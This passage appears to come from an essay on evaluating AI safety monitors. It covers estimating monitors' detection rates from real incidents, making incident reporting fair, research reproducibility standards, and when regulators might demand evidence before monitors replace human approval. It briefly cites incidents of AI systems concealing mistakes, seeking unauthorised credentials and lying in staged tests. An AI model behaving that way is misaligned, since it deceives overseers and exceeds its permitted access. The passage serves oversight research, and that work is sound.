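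Incident reports are much more useful if they record how each incident was discovered. Suppose a monitor flagged 30 confirmed incidents over a year, while users and employees found 20 without its help. If 12 of those 20 were also among the monitor's 30, the monitor caught 60% of the incidents that people found independently. Dividing 30 by 0.6 gives an estimated total of 50 incidents, including 12 that neither the monitor nor people found.

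With only 20 incidents, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. The estimate is probably also too high, because incidents that people notice without a monitor tend to be conspicuous, which makes them easier for a monitor to detect too. Still, even a rough rate from real incidents is a valuable check on results from staged cases, which can be more precise. Six reports covering behaviour as varied as concealing mistakes and seeking unauthorised credentials are too few for this calculation, so companies would have to pool their records.

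Reporting rules can also penalize a company for searching more thoroughly. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, and will look less safe to anyone who only counts incidents. Reports should therefore state how much the company searched.

### Reproducibility rules and the cost of waiting

Israel Mason-Williams and Gabryel Mason-Williams argue in *Reproducibility* that governments should treat stricter research standards as a tool of governance, because policymakers can't tell which findings are sound and better-informed companies can exploit the confusion to shape regulation. The paper recommends preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results. It also suggests that public computing centres could pay for the larger experiments, which is sensible because larger samples in AI research usually need more computing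 time.

One of its examples is a 2010 economics paper, which reported that growth falls sharply once a country's debt passes a certain level. Governments used the paper to justify spending cuts after the financial crisis. Researchers who tried to repeat the analysis ran into missing data and calculation errors, and found no consistent trend across rich countries. Governments can therefore use a faulty result to justify policy before anybody checks it, although in this case they had other reasons for cutting spending and might have done so without the paper.

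The proposed standards also have drawbacks. *Reproducibility* acknowledges that preregistration can lengthen projects and put researchers under more stress, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. Better papers would also solve only some of the problems here, because even a preregistered study with 10,000 staged lies gives a precise answer only about staged lies, not about lies that arise without staging.

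A more serious objection is that requiring strict proof delays useful safeguards. The developer in the last section was considering adding a detector to human approval. Each period of waiting for better evidence costs the developer $150,000 if the detector catches 85% of the actions that people miss, or $56,000 at the pessimistic rate of 38%. Few tests could be worth that cost, because the developer would add the detector at either rate.

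The objection is much weaker when the developer wants to drop human approval. In the same example, the loss per period from dropping approval too early could be more than twice the loss from waiting, so a few months of testing could easily be worth the delay.

A regulator could therefore let companies add monitors freely and demand strong evidence only when they cite a monitor as a reason to remove another safeguard or release a more dangerous model. Some additions would still need evidence, because a detector can itself do harm by blocking most legitimate work or getting innocent people accused of cheating. Companies might also claim that they aren't relaxing any safeguards. For example, a developer that never required human approval removes nothing when it launches a powerful agent with only a monitor to watch it. The rule would therefore have to cover any decision that would be unacceptable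 if the monitor didn't work.
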